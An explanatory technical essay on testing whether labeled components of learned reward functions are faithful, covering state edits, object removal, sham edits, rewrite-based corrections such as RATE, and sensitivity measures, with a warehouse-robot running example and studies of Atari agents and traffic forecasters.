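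The researchers tested both measures in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. A network learned the reward from transitions that occurred in the simulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the learned reward and the true one was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.028 under DARD. DARD was the better guide, since a policy trained on the learned reward did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. The network's large errors were almost all on transitions that could never happen. When the researchers included random pairs of states in the training, the EPIC distance fell to 0.014. They had chosen input features that would make the problem severe, so the size of the gap is not typical.

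Impossible transitions can greatly outnumber possible ones. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 transitions if the agent can jump between any two cells, but fewer than 400 if it can only move to a neighboring cell. They note that the reward of an impossible transition may be unknown or undefined.

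A component that fails only on impossible transitions will never mislead a policy in the same simulator. The failure could matter if the environment's physics later changed. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC has an advantage in that case because it covers transitions that a new environment might allow. A tester should report failures on impossible transitions separately from failures on possible ones.

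Some progress components also include a discount. Wulfe and colleagues give the standard form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Adding such a term to a reward does not change which policies are best. With Φ = −d and γ = 0.99, the step from 10.00 m to 9.98 m scores 0.1198, and the step from 8.00 m to 7.98 m scores 0.0998. The robot moves the same distance in both, so a tester who expected equal scores would wrongly report a fault.

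### Three ways to make the comparison

So far, the tester has edited a state and scored it immediately, or after a single step. The tester could also run the simulation for longer after the edit, or leave the state unedited and have the robot take different actions from it:

| Method | What it holds fixed | Can the compared states occur? | What the difference in scores measures |
|---|---|---|---|
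| edit and score at once | every variable except the edited one and those computed from it | not always | the direct effect of the factor |
| edit, then simulate forward | the other variables at the start, and the actions or the policy afterward | only if the edited starting state can | the total effect of the factor |
| take different actions from the same state | the whole starting state | yes, if the starting state can | the effect of the actions, through every factor they change |

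Scoring the edited state immediately is the best test of whether a label is faithful, because the second condition concerns direct effects. But the edit may produce a state the robot could never reach, in which case a strange output could just mean that the network wasn't trained on similar states.

Simulating forward makes the later states obey the physics, but an impossible starting state is still impossible. If the tester replays the same actions in both copies, the comparison shows how contact changes the robot's motion and power. If the policy chooses the actions, the robot may back away from the shelf, and the comparison also includes that reaction. Short runs are easier to interpret because small differences can grow quickly.

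Taking different actions avoids impossible states. The robot 1 cm from the shelf could drive forward and touch it, or stay where it is. But driving forward also changes the robot's power, speed and progress, so a change in the energy output would not show that the component penalizes contact. To isolate the effect of contact, the tester could try many sequences of actions and keep pairs of final states that differ in contact but nearly match in everything else. This is laborious, and such pairs may not exist.

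In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explained a whole learned reward by varying the actions, again without labeled components. They argue that editing single states can create situations that no sequence of actions could reach, and can miss what the reward encourages over several steps. Each of their explanations pairs a short stretch of recorded behavior with an alternative that starts in the same state, and gives the average reward for each. If a car's average reward is 4 when it drives straight and 2 when it swerves, a person might guess that the reward penalizes swerving.

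Their experiment used a grid world in which a player rescues seven people from a burning building. A search algorithm chose the alternatives according to six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity to the original and short length. The researchers then trained a second network on 800 pairs of originals and alternatives to see how well it could predict the learned reward for new stretches of behavior. Each stretch was described by 46 handwritten features. The network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, though it learned much more from these pairs than from pairs made with random actions. To explain the remaining error, the researchers suggest that there may have been too few examples, that the features may have lost information, and that the learned reward itself was noisy. They tested only one reward in one environment, and no people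 took part.

Someone testing labels should decide how to choose alternative actions before seeing any scores. Choosing actions for their large differences in reward, as the labeling does, would make a component look more sensitive than it usually is.

The choice of actions also matters if time steps are short. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with small time steps and smooth rewards. Even a faithful component may then give almost the same output for one step forward and one step back. Running each alternative for more steps makes the difference easier to see.

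### Testing game-playing agents by editing games

Researchers have also used similar state edits to test claims about agents that play Atari games. They tested policies, not reward components, by measuring an agent's score, its behavior or the parts of the screen that influenced it.

Toybox, by Tosch and colleagues, contains new versions of three games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit that state and resume play. The standard collection of Atari games did not allow this, so researchers could not test popular claims about what agents had learned. One such claim was that agents learn to tunnel through the wall of bricks in Breakout so that the ball bounces behind it and clears many bricks quickly.

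To test whether an agent could build tunnels, Tosch and colleagues removed all but one brick from a column, leaving a nearly finished tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit the last brick. They repeated this for every brick on the board. An agent that could build tunnels should have shown some symmetry in where it finished them. Instead, the tested agent cleared one central column very quickly, was a little slower on some bricks to the left, and took about the same time on each of the rest. It sent the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged.

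They also launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles. The agent coped with many angles it had probably never seen, but scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally. No action could have scored from that state, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounced from side to side forever without reaching a brick. Before counting a failure, a tester should check that a correct response is possible in the edited state.

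In Amidar, the researchers replaced the enemies' fixed loops with other ways of moving and started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but the researchers noticed that it was using up its jumps at the start of the game to get past enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their original loops. It seemed to have memorized the loops more than it had learned to avoid enemies, and the jumps had hidden this in the first test.

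Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test explanations based on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most influence a network's output. They found 11 papers that used these maps to support a total of 46 claims about agents. Only three of those claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims based on saliency maps.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, since the heat map lit up around them. If so, moving the bricks sideways should move the bright area with the tunnel without changing its brightness much. Instead, the brightness depended on where the tunnel was. The area faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

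The second claim concerned the score displayed in Amidar, which was often as bright as the player in the heat maps. Perhaps the agent used the score to guide where it went next. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every so often, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse to differing degrees, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in the agent's reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. The edits showed that the displayed score affected play, but the heat maps were a poor guide to the size of the effect.

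In the last test, the researchers checked whether Amidar's enemies became brighter as they got closer to the player. In recorded play, one enemy's distance had a correlation of −0.275 with its brightness, so it tended to be brighter when it was nearer. But when the researchers moved that enemy closer and farther away, the correlation was only −0.028. Something else that varied with distance must have produced most of the recorded pattern. A heat map of a collision component could mislead in the same way, so a bright shelf in the map is a reason to test the component by moving the shelf.

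Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, edited the original Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so their software, HackAtari, changes values in the game's memory while it runs. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In Pong, for example, the enemy paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can learn to use the paddle's position as a spurious cue for the ball's. One variation holds the paddle still while the ball is moving toward the agent, by repeatedly overwriting the paddle's vertical position with its previous value. A single edit would not be enough, because the game would move the paddle again on the next frame. A tester who wants to hold the warehouse robot's power fixed while simulating forward would also have to keep resetting it.

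The researchers chose 15 variations, each of a different game, that they expected people to find easier or about as hard as the original. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. About 130 people each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People did much better on 11 of the variations, somewhat better on two and worse on two. The agents, which had trained only on the original games, mostly got worse. IMPALA, the most robust of those that learned from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

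Some agents received lists of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Color changes hardly affected them, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores. So the agents' difficulties did not come only from how the games looked.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts. The comparison with people supports this, since it suggests the variations were unlikely to be simply harder. But a lower score does not identify the shortcut, because the agent may have relied on the thing that changed, or it may have made one odd move and then ended up in situations it had never seen. Scoring a reward component immediately after an edit avoids the second possibility, since the agent has not yet acted.

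## Removing and swapping objects, and correcting for imperfect edits

A tester can remove, add, or replace objects, or swap the positions of two, to find out which objects a collision component responds to. Moving a shelf by a centimeter can show that the component responds to contact, but not what counts as an obstacle. A network that uses camera images, for example, might respond to anything red, or only to boxes.

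Suppose the warehouse robot has just driven into a red box at a speed of 1, and a blue box of the same size and shape stands 3 m away. If "collision" means contact with any obstacle, the output should be −10, and each edit has a definite expected result:

| Edit | What it tests | Expected "collision" output |
|---|---|---|
| remove the red box | whether the object is necessary for the penalty | rises from −10 to 0 |
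| remove the blue box | whether a distant object matters | stays at −10 |
| start without contact and put a box against the robot | whether the object is sufficient for the penalty | falls from 0 to −10 |
| replace the red box with another blue one of the same shape | whether color counts | stays at −10 |
| replace the red box with a red barrel that also touches the robot | whether shape counts | stays at −10 |
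| make the red and blue boxes trade places | whether the object's identity or its place counts | stays at −10 |

Together, the two replacements distinguish a component that follows the color red from one that recognizes only boxes. The first would rise to 0 with the blue box and stay at −10 with the red barrel, while the second would do the opposite. When two boxes trade places, the scene still contains the same objects, so any change in the output must come from which object is where. A broken component that always outputs −10 would pass four of the six tests, so the tester also needs edits that should change the output.

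Removal can mislead if the robot is touching two boxes at once. Removing either box leaves the robot in contact with the other, so the output should stay at −10 even though both boxes matter. The tester has to remove both to see the effect. Insertion is also limited, because it only shows that an object is sufficient in the scene being tested. For example, the robot's learned collision component passes the insertion test at full speed but fails it at low speed.

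### Deleting and adding goals

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used edits of this kind to study whole learned rewards, without labeled components. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply methods for interpreting neural networks to reward functions.

In the first environment, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the goal and 0 otherwise. A network learned to predict this reward from pairs of images taken before and after each step of an expert policy.

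The researchers computed how strongly each pixel influenced the output, and found that the network relied mainly on the "after" image. This was odd, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it. The environment's code finds the goal's position in the "before" image, then checks whether the agent covers that position in the "after" image. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, which was to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in the "after" image and 1 if not. In training the two rules always agreed, since the goal only disappeared when the agent stood on it.

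They tested the guess with handmade scenes:

| Scene after the step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| no goal anywhere | 0 | about 1 |
| two goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | about 0 |
| many goals, with the agent on one of them | 1 | strongly negative |

So reaching a goal was neither necessary nor sufficient for a high output. The guess doesn't fully explain the third result, for which it predicted 0. That result suggests that the network penalized visible goals, with a larger penalty when many were visible.

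Michaud and colleagues also trained reward networks for two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, a submarine game. They blurred parts of the screen to make heat maps of what affected each network's output. The maps highlighted mostly the ball in Breakout, but the score display in Seaquest. Seaquest's displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could predict the reward just by detecting that some pixels had changed. Breakout's display updates one step too late to help. When the researchers removed the display from both games, the Breakout reward worked as before and the Seaquest reward became very noisy. Atrey and colleagues had found heat maps to be a poor guide to what game-playing agents rely on, but here the edits supported the maps.

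### A false label on a useful reward

The learned gridworld reward trained good policies, which you would not expect from the handmade scenes alone. Michaud and colleagues tested it in the original gridworld and in a second one that had a goal in both corners. In both, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost exactly as much true reward as policies trained on the true reward. In the second gridworld, the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative the rest of the time, so reaching a goal still scored higher even though the values were wrong.

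The Atari results were less tidy. The table shows how much true reward the policies earned after 10 million steps of training:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

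Relative to the true reward, the Seaquest reward did better without the display than with it, even though removing the display ruined its main cue. The Breakout reward, which the edit hardly affected, did worse in both conditions.

These results show that a reward can be useful even if its label is not faithful. A reward is useful if it trains good policies, which depends mostly on how it ranks outcomes. Multiplying every output by ten leaves the best policy the same, while a small change such as swapping the scores of the two best states can alter it completely. If someone had labeled the gridworld reward "reached the goal", the label would have been false, although the reward was useful in both gridworlds.

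The false label would still mislead people. Someone reading a chart of reward components would think the agent had reached a goal whenever the goal was missing. A designer who added the component to other terms would expect it to give a bonus of 1 for reaching a goal, but in the gridworld with two goals it would give a small penalty for not reaching one.

### Deleting road users

To judge the response to a deletion, a tester has to know the correct response. In Michaud and colleagues' gridworld, the reward code specified it. Recorded traffic has no such code, so Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, relied on human judgment. They tested networks that forecast a self-driving car's path. Their experiment did not involve reward components, but it shows that results can depend heavily on which objects are deleted.

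For each 20-second scene from a large set of recorded drives, five people marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. One vote was enough to count a road user as relevant, because wrongly deleting a relevant one would spoil the test. Even so, only 13% of the road users in an average scene were relevant. The researchers deleted all the others and ran the forecasts again. Since the deleted road users were supposed to be irrelevant, the car's true path stayed the same, and a good forecast should have too.

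Each network predicted six possible paths, and its error was the average distance between the true path and the closest prediction. The deletions changed this error by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 m, depending on the network, or 25% to 38% of the original error. Most forecasts barely changed, but a few changed by more than a meter, some by as much as 8 m.

The size of the change was hard to see in the networks' overall accuracy. MultiPath++'s average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m, because its forecasts got better in about 43% of scenes and worse in most of the rest, and these changes largely canceled out. The average absolute change in error was 0.141 m per scene.

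The number of deletions also mattered. Averaged over all the networks, the changes in error were:

| Deleted road users | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| all the relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| all the irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| as many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |

The first two rows suggest that the networks hardly distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users. The third shows that much of the similarity came from deleting far more of the irrelevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty roads may have been rare in training, or that the networks used parked cars to infer where the road was, although the networks also had a map.

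Rahimi, Luan and colleagues argue in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) that this benchmark gives a biased picture of robustness. The people marking the scenes did not have to trace chains of influence. In a line of five cars, for example, they only had to mark the one directly ahead, although braking by the first car would eventually slow the self-driving car. They also judged road users one by one, while the test deleted them in groups. If two pedestrians each block the road, removing either one leaves the car stopped, but removing both lets it go. Roelofs and colleagues had used this example to criticize methods that measure relevance by deleting one road user at a time.

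Rahimi and colleagues therefore worked with simulated crowds of up to 18 pedestrians. They removed one pedestrian, reran the simulation and measured how far another pedestrian's path moved. This gave them the true effect of each removal without anyone having to judge it. Removing more than two apparently irrelevant pedestrians together often did change the path. For single removals, the forecasting networks' errors about irrelevant pedestrians were only about a tenth as large as their errors about relevant ones. The networks mainly erred by underestimating real influences, especially indirect ones.

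This shows that a tester should work out the expected result for the exact edit, including any combination of deletions. It does not show that the traffic forecasts were sound, because the simulated pedestrians follow much simpler rules than drivers. The expected result is easy to work out for a collision component in a simulator, because the tester can delete the boxes and check whether the robot is still touching anything.

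### Object edits for a robot arm

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes eight edits to images of robot arms at work. Its reward network compares two moments in a task and estimates how much progress the robot made between them, so it has a single output and no labeled components. Four of the edits break the task and should lower the estimate, while the other four change only the scene's appearance and should not affect it.

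| Edit | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| wrong object | the gripper holds or approaches a different object | the gripper's position and opening |
| empty grasp | nothing is between the gripper's fingers | the gripper's position and opening |
| non-release | the object is still in the gripper after the robot should have let go | the object's identity and the gripper's current position |
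| target replacement | a different kind of object takes the target's place | the target's location and approximate size in the image |
| occlusion | a hand, box or cloth partly hides the scene | everything behind it |
| background | small changes far from the gripper | the target, the robot and the area of contact |
| distractors | a few unrelated objects appear or disappear | every object that the task needs |
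| color | one or two unrelated objects change color | the target's color and the shape and position of every object |

In all eight edits, the robot's joints, the camera's viewpoint and the image quality should stay the same, and any new object needs believable support, lighting and shadows. The "non-release" edit starts when the robot should have released the object, because holding it before then isn't a failure. If the instruction names a color, as in "pick up the red cup", the color edit does not recolor the cup.

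Harmful and harmless edits are more informative together than separately, because a reward that ignores the objects would pass every test with a harmless edit, and one that drops whenever the scene looks unfamiliar would pass every test with a harmful edit.

Xu and colleagues used the edits to make training data and to test the trained network. On episodes with harmless edits, the correlation between the order of the network's progress estimates and the true order of events was 0.906. It rose to 0.958 when the network also saw images from other moments in the original, unedited episode. But this measure only compares moments within an edited episode. If adding a distractor lowered the estimated progress equally at every moment, the order and therefore the score would stay the same. Testing a label would require comparing each edited image with its original.

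### Edits that change too much

Xu and colleagues made these edits with Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, an AI image editor, rather than in a simulator. They sent it the images with written instructions about what to change and what to keep. Each request also included up to 13 other images from the same camera and episode to show what the target looked like and where it had been. Instructions like these make unwanted changes less likely but cannot rule them out.

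*ACEdit* (2026) reports that two versions of an image editor made a hiker in a picture smile, as instructed, but also removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added. Similarly, if an editor that removes a box also brightens the floor, the tester may attribute the effect of the brighter floor to the box.

An obvious check is to ask the editor for no change. Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*, repeatedly gave image editors the instruction "Make everything unchanged", and the images drifted a little further from the original each time. They also tested editors on series of ten real edits, with an AI model judging each result. The open-source editor Qwen-Image-Edit completed the first three edits without a failure in 98% of the series, but all ten in only 3%. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 completed all ten in 96%. Recent editors are therefore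 much more reliable, though a reward network may react to changes too small for a judge to notice.

A sham edit can ask for no change, or it can remove an object and then put it back. In a simulator, the restored scene should score exactly the same as the original, but with an image editor some difference in score is normal. The tester can run many sham edits to see how large that difference usually is, and should be wary of any measured effect that is no larger.

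Testers with a simulator can avoid most of these problems by deleting the object from the simulator state and rendering the scene again. Image editors are mainly useful for footage from real cameras, which has no simulator state to edit.

### Correcting an effect by editing twice

A sham edit can also help correct the measured effect. Consider an image that shows a box, and a reward component that gives these scores:

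| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| original, with the box | −1.0 |
| box removed | −0.5 |
| box removed and put back | −1.3 |

The naive effect of removing the box is −0.5 − (−1.0) = +0.5. But the last image also shows the box and scores 0.3 lower than the original, so the editing itself must have lowered the score. The corrected effect is the difference between the scores of the two edited images, −0.5 − (−1.3) = +0.8. If editing lowers both scores by the same amount, that amount cancels out.

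Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed this correction in *RATE* for reward models that score text written by AI systems. To measure how much a positive tone, for example, affects a reward model's score, they had a language model rewrite a text to change only its tone. The language model tended to make other changes too, such as fixing typos, so they had it rewrite the result to restore the original tone and compared the two rewrites.

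One of their examples is a film review full of typos that began "It wsa great to see". They tested the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not change the reward model's score. The original scored −7.6 and a rewrite beginning with "Great" scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, beginning with "It was great", also scored −5.6. The corrected effect was therefore zero, and the whole difference came from fixing the typos.

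In general, let Re(y,1) be text y rewritten to have the property and Re(y,0) be y rewritten to lack it. For a text that starts out with the property, the estimated effect of having it is

R(Re(Re(y,0),1)) − R(Re(y,0)).

For a text that starts out without the property, it is

R(Re(y,1)) − R(Re(Re(y,1),0)).

RATE averages these differences over many texts. For images, the first formula means removing a box and putting it back, and the second means adding a box and taking it away. The two averages can differ because a box may matter more in scenes where boxes usually appear.

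### When the correction works

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct, apart from random error that shrinks as the number of texts grows, under two main assumptions:

1. The unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The language model is as likely to fix a typo when it adds the property as when it removes it.
2. The unintended changes add a separate amount to the reward, which does not depend on whether the text has the property.

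The proof starts from the second assumption, that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the property and a part that depends on the unintended changes. Under the first assumption, the part from unintended changes has the same average in both rewritten versions, so it cancels when one average reward is subtracted from the other. The researchers present these assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and don't claim that they hold in every case.

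They also tested the method in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In the vowel experiment, they added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, and increased the share of misspelled words step by step. The corrected estimate stayed near zero, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing the two groups' average scores became increasingly negative.

In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a network that rates how positive a review is. They chose the reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The effect estimated by the simple comparison rose accordingly, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted slightly, and the corrected estimate stayed near zero. A third test measured the effect of an answer's helpfulness, which should matter. As the researchers made the helpful answers in the sample more complex, the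 simple comparison gave an increasingly large effect, while the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant.

On several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller with the correction than with the simple comparison. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly an artifact of how people measured it.

All this evidence comes from text, and there are reasons to doubt the first assumption for images. An editor has to invent the floor behind a box to remove it and draw a box to put it back, and it may do one better than the other. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an AI judge gave ordinary rewrites an average of 9.38 out of 10 when they added a property and 7.97 when they removed one, which suggests a similar difference even in text. Zhao and colleagues also found that damage can build up with each edit, and the restored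 image has been edited twice instead of once.

In the example with the box, two edits lowered the score by 0.3, but the three scores do not show how much of this happened in the first edit. The true effect of removing the box depends on the answer:

| Damage after the first edit | Damage after the second edit | True effect of removal |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| −0.15 | −0.3 | +0.65 |
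| 0 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The correction is right in the first row, and the naive estimate is right in the last. If the damage builds up evenly, the true value is halfway between them. The tester could then compare the image without the box with one that the editor has processed once without changing anything, so that both have gone through one edit. This helps only if an edit that changes nothing does about as much damage as a real one.

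The second assumption can fail too. The warehouse robot's learned collision component, −10C·min(v,1), penalizes contact more at higher speeds. Suppose a version of it estimates speed from images, and editing makes the robot appear to move at 0.8 instead of 1. The original scores −10, the image without the box scores 0, and the restored image scores −8. The naive effect of +10 is correct here, and the "corrected" effect of +8 is wrong, because apparent speed affects the score only when there is contact.

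Neither estimate helps if the edit gets the factor itself wrong. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewriting to study AI judges, treats accidental changes to the quality being judged separately from other unwanted changes. An image editor makes a comparable mistake if it puts the box back a few centimeters from the robot, so they no longer touch. A faithful component should then give no penalty, so editing twice would make it look as if it ignored boxes. In a simulator the tester can read the contact directly, but someone has to check edited images by eye.

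### Do impossible scenes matter?

Even a perfect edit can produce a scene that would never occur, so a strange response may only reflect an unfamiliar scene. Michaud and colleagues' gridworld always had a goal, so the training data didn't show what the reward should be without one, and no policy in that gridworld could exploit the reward's errors on scenes with no goal. Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiment supports this objection, since a reward with large errors on impossible transitions still trained good policies.

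But unfamiliarity does not explain all the results. Breakout and Seaquest always show the score, so removing it made both games look unfamiliar, but only the Seaquest reward changed much. In the gridworld, the researchers had guessed the shortcut before they made the edited scenes, and the results with no goal and with two goals matched that guess. A network responding at random to unfamiliar images would be unlikely to match it.

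As with impossible transitions, the errors could matter if the environment changed. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that deletes every goal when the agent touches it. Their learned reward would then be positive when the agent touched the object, although the true reward would be zero. In a warehouse, a new type of shelf or a change in lighting could make previously impossible images common.

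The range of states that a label is specified to cover determines how much an impossible scene matters for it. If a label is meant to apply only when there is a goal, a wrong output in a scene without one does not make the label false, but the designer can learn from it where not to reuse the component.

The tester can often avoid the problem with a less drastic edit. Moving the red box 3 m away ends the contact just as deleting it would, and leaves an ordinary warehouse scene. If deletion is necessary, the tester can delete an equal number of distant objects from another copy of the scene, as Roelofs and colleagues did with irrelevant road users. If the collision output changes about as much in that copy, the component is probably responding to the emptier scene rather than to the loss of contact.

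## Measuring on-target and off-target sensitivity

Editing one state can reveal a fault, as moving a shelf by a centimeter did for the warehouse robot, but it cannot show how large the fault usually is or how often it occurs. The tester therefore makes the same edits in many base states and records the results in a response table, with a row for each edited factor, a column for each component, and the component's mean change in each cell.

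Suppose the base states come from the robot's training data and have a speed of 1. The tester edits one factor at a time and holds the other variables fixed:

| Edit | collision | energy | progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| contact from 0 to 1 | −10 | −2 | 0 |
| power from 2 to 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| progress from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reference functions would give the same table, except that contact would not change energy.

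The table should also have rows for variables that no label names, such as speed, and for suspected spurious cues, such as the color of a box. Raising the speed from 1 to 2 during contact would give a row of zeros, because the collision component depends on speed only below 1. Finding that fault requires editing contact and speed together, in combinations outside the training data.

### Gain and off-target ratio

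A change of 2 points is large for energy but small for collision, so the cells are hard to compare directly. Two measures, defined here for testing labels and not taken from the literature, put them on a common scale.

Let Δ_j R_c(s) be the change in component c when the tester edits factor j in base state s. Let R*_c be the component's reference function, and let E be the average over base states. Then:

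- on-target gain of c = E[Δ_c R_c] / E[Δ_c R*_c]
- off-target ratio of c for factor j = E|Δ_j R_c| / |E[Δ_c R*_c]|

The denominator of the off-target ratio comes from a standard edit of the component's own factor, which the tester chooses in advance. With the three edits above as the standard ones, the results are:

| Component | Gain | Ratio for contact | Ratio for power | Ratio for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
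| collision | 1.0 | own factor | 0 | 0 |
| energy | 1.0 | 1.0 | own factor | 0 |
| progress | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | own factor |

The energy component has a perfect gain but fails because its off-target ratio is too high. Editing contact changes that component by 2 points, as much as a 4-unit rise in power should.

A gain of 0.5 means a component responds half as much as it should, and a negative gain means it responds in the wrong direction. The control cost learned from unweighted logs would have a gain of 10.

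The off-target ratio divides by the prescribed response because dividing by the measured one could hide a fault. If the energy component were −5P − 2C, raising power from 2 to 6 would lower it by 20 points. Dividing contact's 2-point effect by those 20 points would make contact seem to matter only a tenth as much as power. The choice of denominator also matters in the traffic forecasts of Roelofs and colleagues, who tested the effect of deleting irrelevant road users. A version of MultiPath++ that forecast every road user's path had the largest change in meters, at 0.226 m, but the smallest relative to its original error, at 25.1%, because that error was already 0.900 m.

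The off-target ratio also depends on the standard edit. If the edit raised power from 0 to 12, the prescribed response would be −6 and energy's off-target ratio for contact would fall to 0.33. A reasonable choice is a change common in the training data, such as the range covered by the middle half of the states. The tester should report the edit along with the ratio.

### Edit sizes and directions

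A gain of 1.0 for one edit does not show that a component has the right shape. Suppose the energy component were −P²/16. Raising power from 2 to 6 would lower the component by 2, as prescribed, but the gain would be 0.75 for an edit from 2 to 4 and 2.25 for an edit from 6 to 12. The tester should therefore try several sizes across the specified range and plot the response against edit size. Very small edits may produce changes no larger than those from sham edits, while very large ones may go outside the range where the label is supposed to hold.

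*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) plots curves of this kind for two reward models that score text written by AI systems, Skywork and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, such as agreement and helpfulness, Nadaf found an associated direction in the models' internal activity. Instead of editing the inputs, Nadaf added between −2 and 2 units of this direction to the internal activity and measured the score. Skywork's curves were almost perfectly straight, and a unit of helpfulness raised its score by 0.847 points. In ArmoRM, a unit of helpfulness raised the score by only 0.0079. ArmoRM combines separate scores for 19 objectives, but this experiment measured only the overall score.

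ArmoRM appears almost insensitive to helpfulness mostly because its scores cover a much smaller range than Skywork's. In the helpfulness tests, the average gap between the better and worse answers was 6.4 points for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Dividing each model's slope by its gap gives 0.13 for Skywork and 0.10 for ArmoRM.

The tester should also make each edit in both directions, since a component might respond when contact begins but not when it ends. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes such a test for reward models that score answers to math problems. The researchers changed the final answer from correct to wrong in 100 examples from each dataset, and from wrong to correct in another 100. They reported the mean change in score and the share of examples in which the score moved the right way. Both numbers are useful because a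 mean change of −2 could come from a drop of 2 in every state or a drop of 20 in a tenth of them.

### When responses cancel

If contact raised the energy output by 2 points in half the base states and lowered it by 2 in the other half, the mean change would be zero. The off-target ratio therefore uses absolute changes, as Roelofs and colleagues did for their traffic forecasts.

Measuring errors instead of outputs can also hide a response. If an edit moves a component from 1 point too low to 1 point too high, its absolute error stays the same although its output has changed by 2 points. To avoid a similar problem, Roelofs and colleagues also compared the predicted paths directly. They divided the road into half-meter squares and calculated how much the squares crossed by the old and new predictions overlapped.

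With absolute changes, random disturbances no longer average out, so even a faithful component will have an off-target ratio slightly above zero if the editing process adds noise. The tester should compare this ratio with the ratio from sham edits.

### Reading the network instead

Making thousands of edits is more work than inspecting the network once, but Nadaf's results suggest that inspection can give the wrong answer. Each of the two language reward models has 32 layers, and each layer has two parts that add to the final score. Linear attribution calculates how much each of these 64 parts adds. Activation patching is an experiment that replaces one part's activity with its activity on a worse answer, reruns the rest of the network and measures how far the score moves.

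Attribution did not predict causal importance in either model. The average rank correlation between attribution and patching was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. On a helpfulness example in Skywork, a part of the last layer added the most to the score, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a part of the first layer moved the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts can compensate for a change late in the network, while all later layers depend on the early ones.

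The evidence is thin because the comparison used only six pairs of answers, one for each of three qualities in each of two models, while other experiments in the paper used about 695 pairs per model. The comparison also examined parts inside a network rather than labeled outputs, but a chart of reward components can lead to the same mistake. If the energy bar is at −3, energy contributes exactly −3 to the total. The bar does not show how much of that comes from power, which can be measured by changing the power.

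### Averages and worst cases

Averages can also hide a large but rare response. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) proposed the interventional robustness score, which gives more weight to the worst case. They designed it for features that a network learns from unlabeled images. Ideally, each feature captures one factor, such as an object's size, and doesn't respond to the others.

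Let Z be the feature, I the factor it should capture and J the other factors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set I to a value i and average Z over everything else.
2. Also set J to a value j, and measure how far the average moves.
3. Find the largest such movement over all values of J.
4. Average this over the values of I, weighted by how often they occur.

With d for distance, the score is

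IRS = 1 − E_i[ max_j d( E[Z | do(I=i)], E[Z | do(I=i, J=j)] ) ] / M,

where M is the largest distance between Z and its overall average when nothing is held fixed. A score of 1 means that the other factors make no difference.

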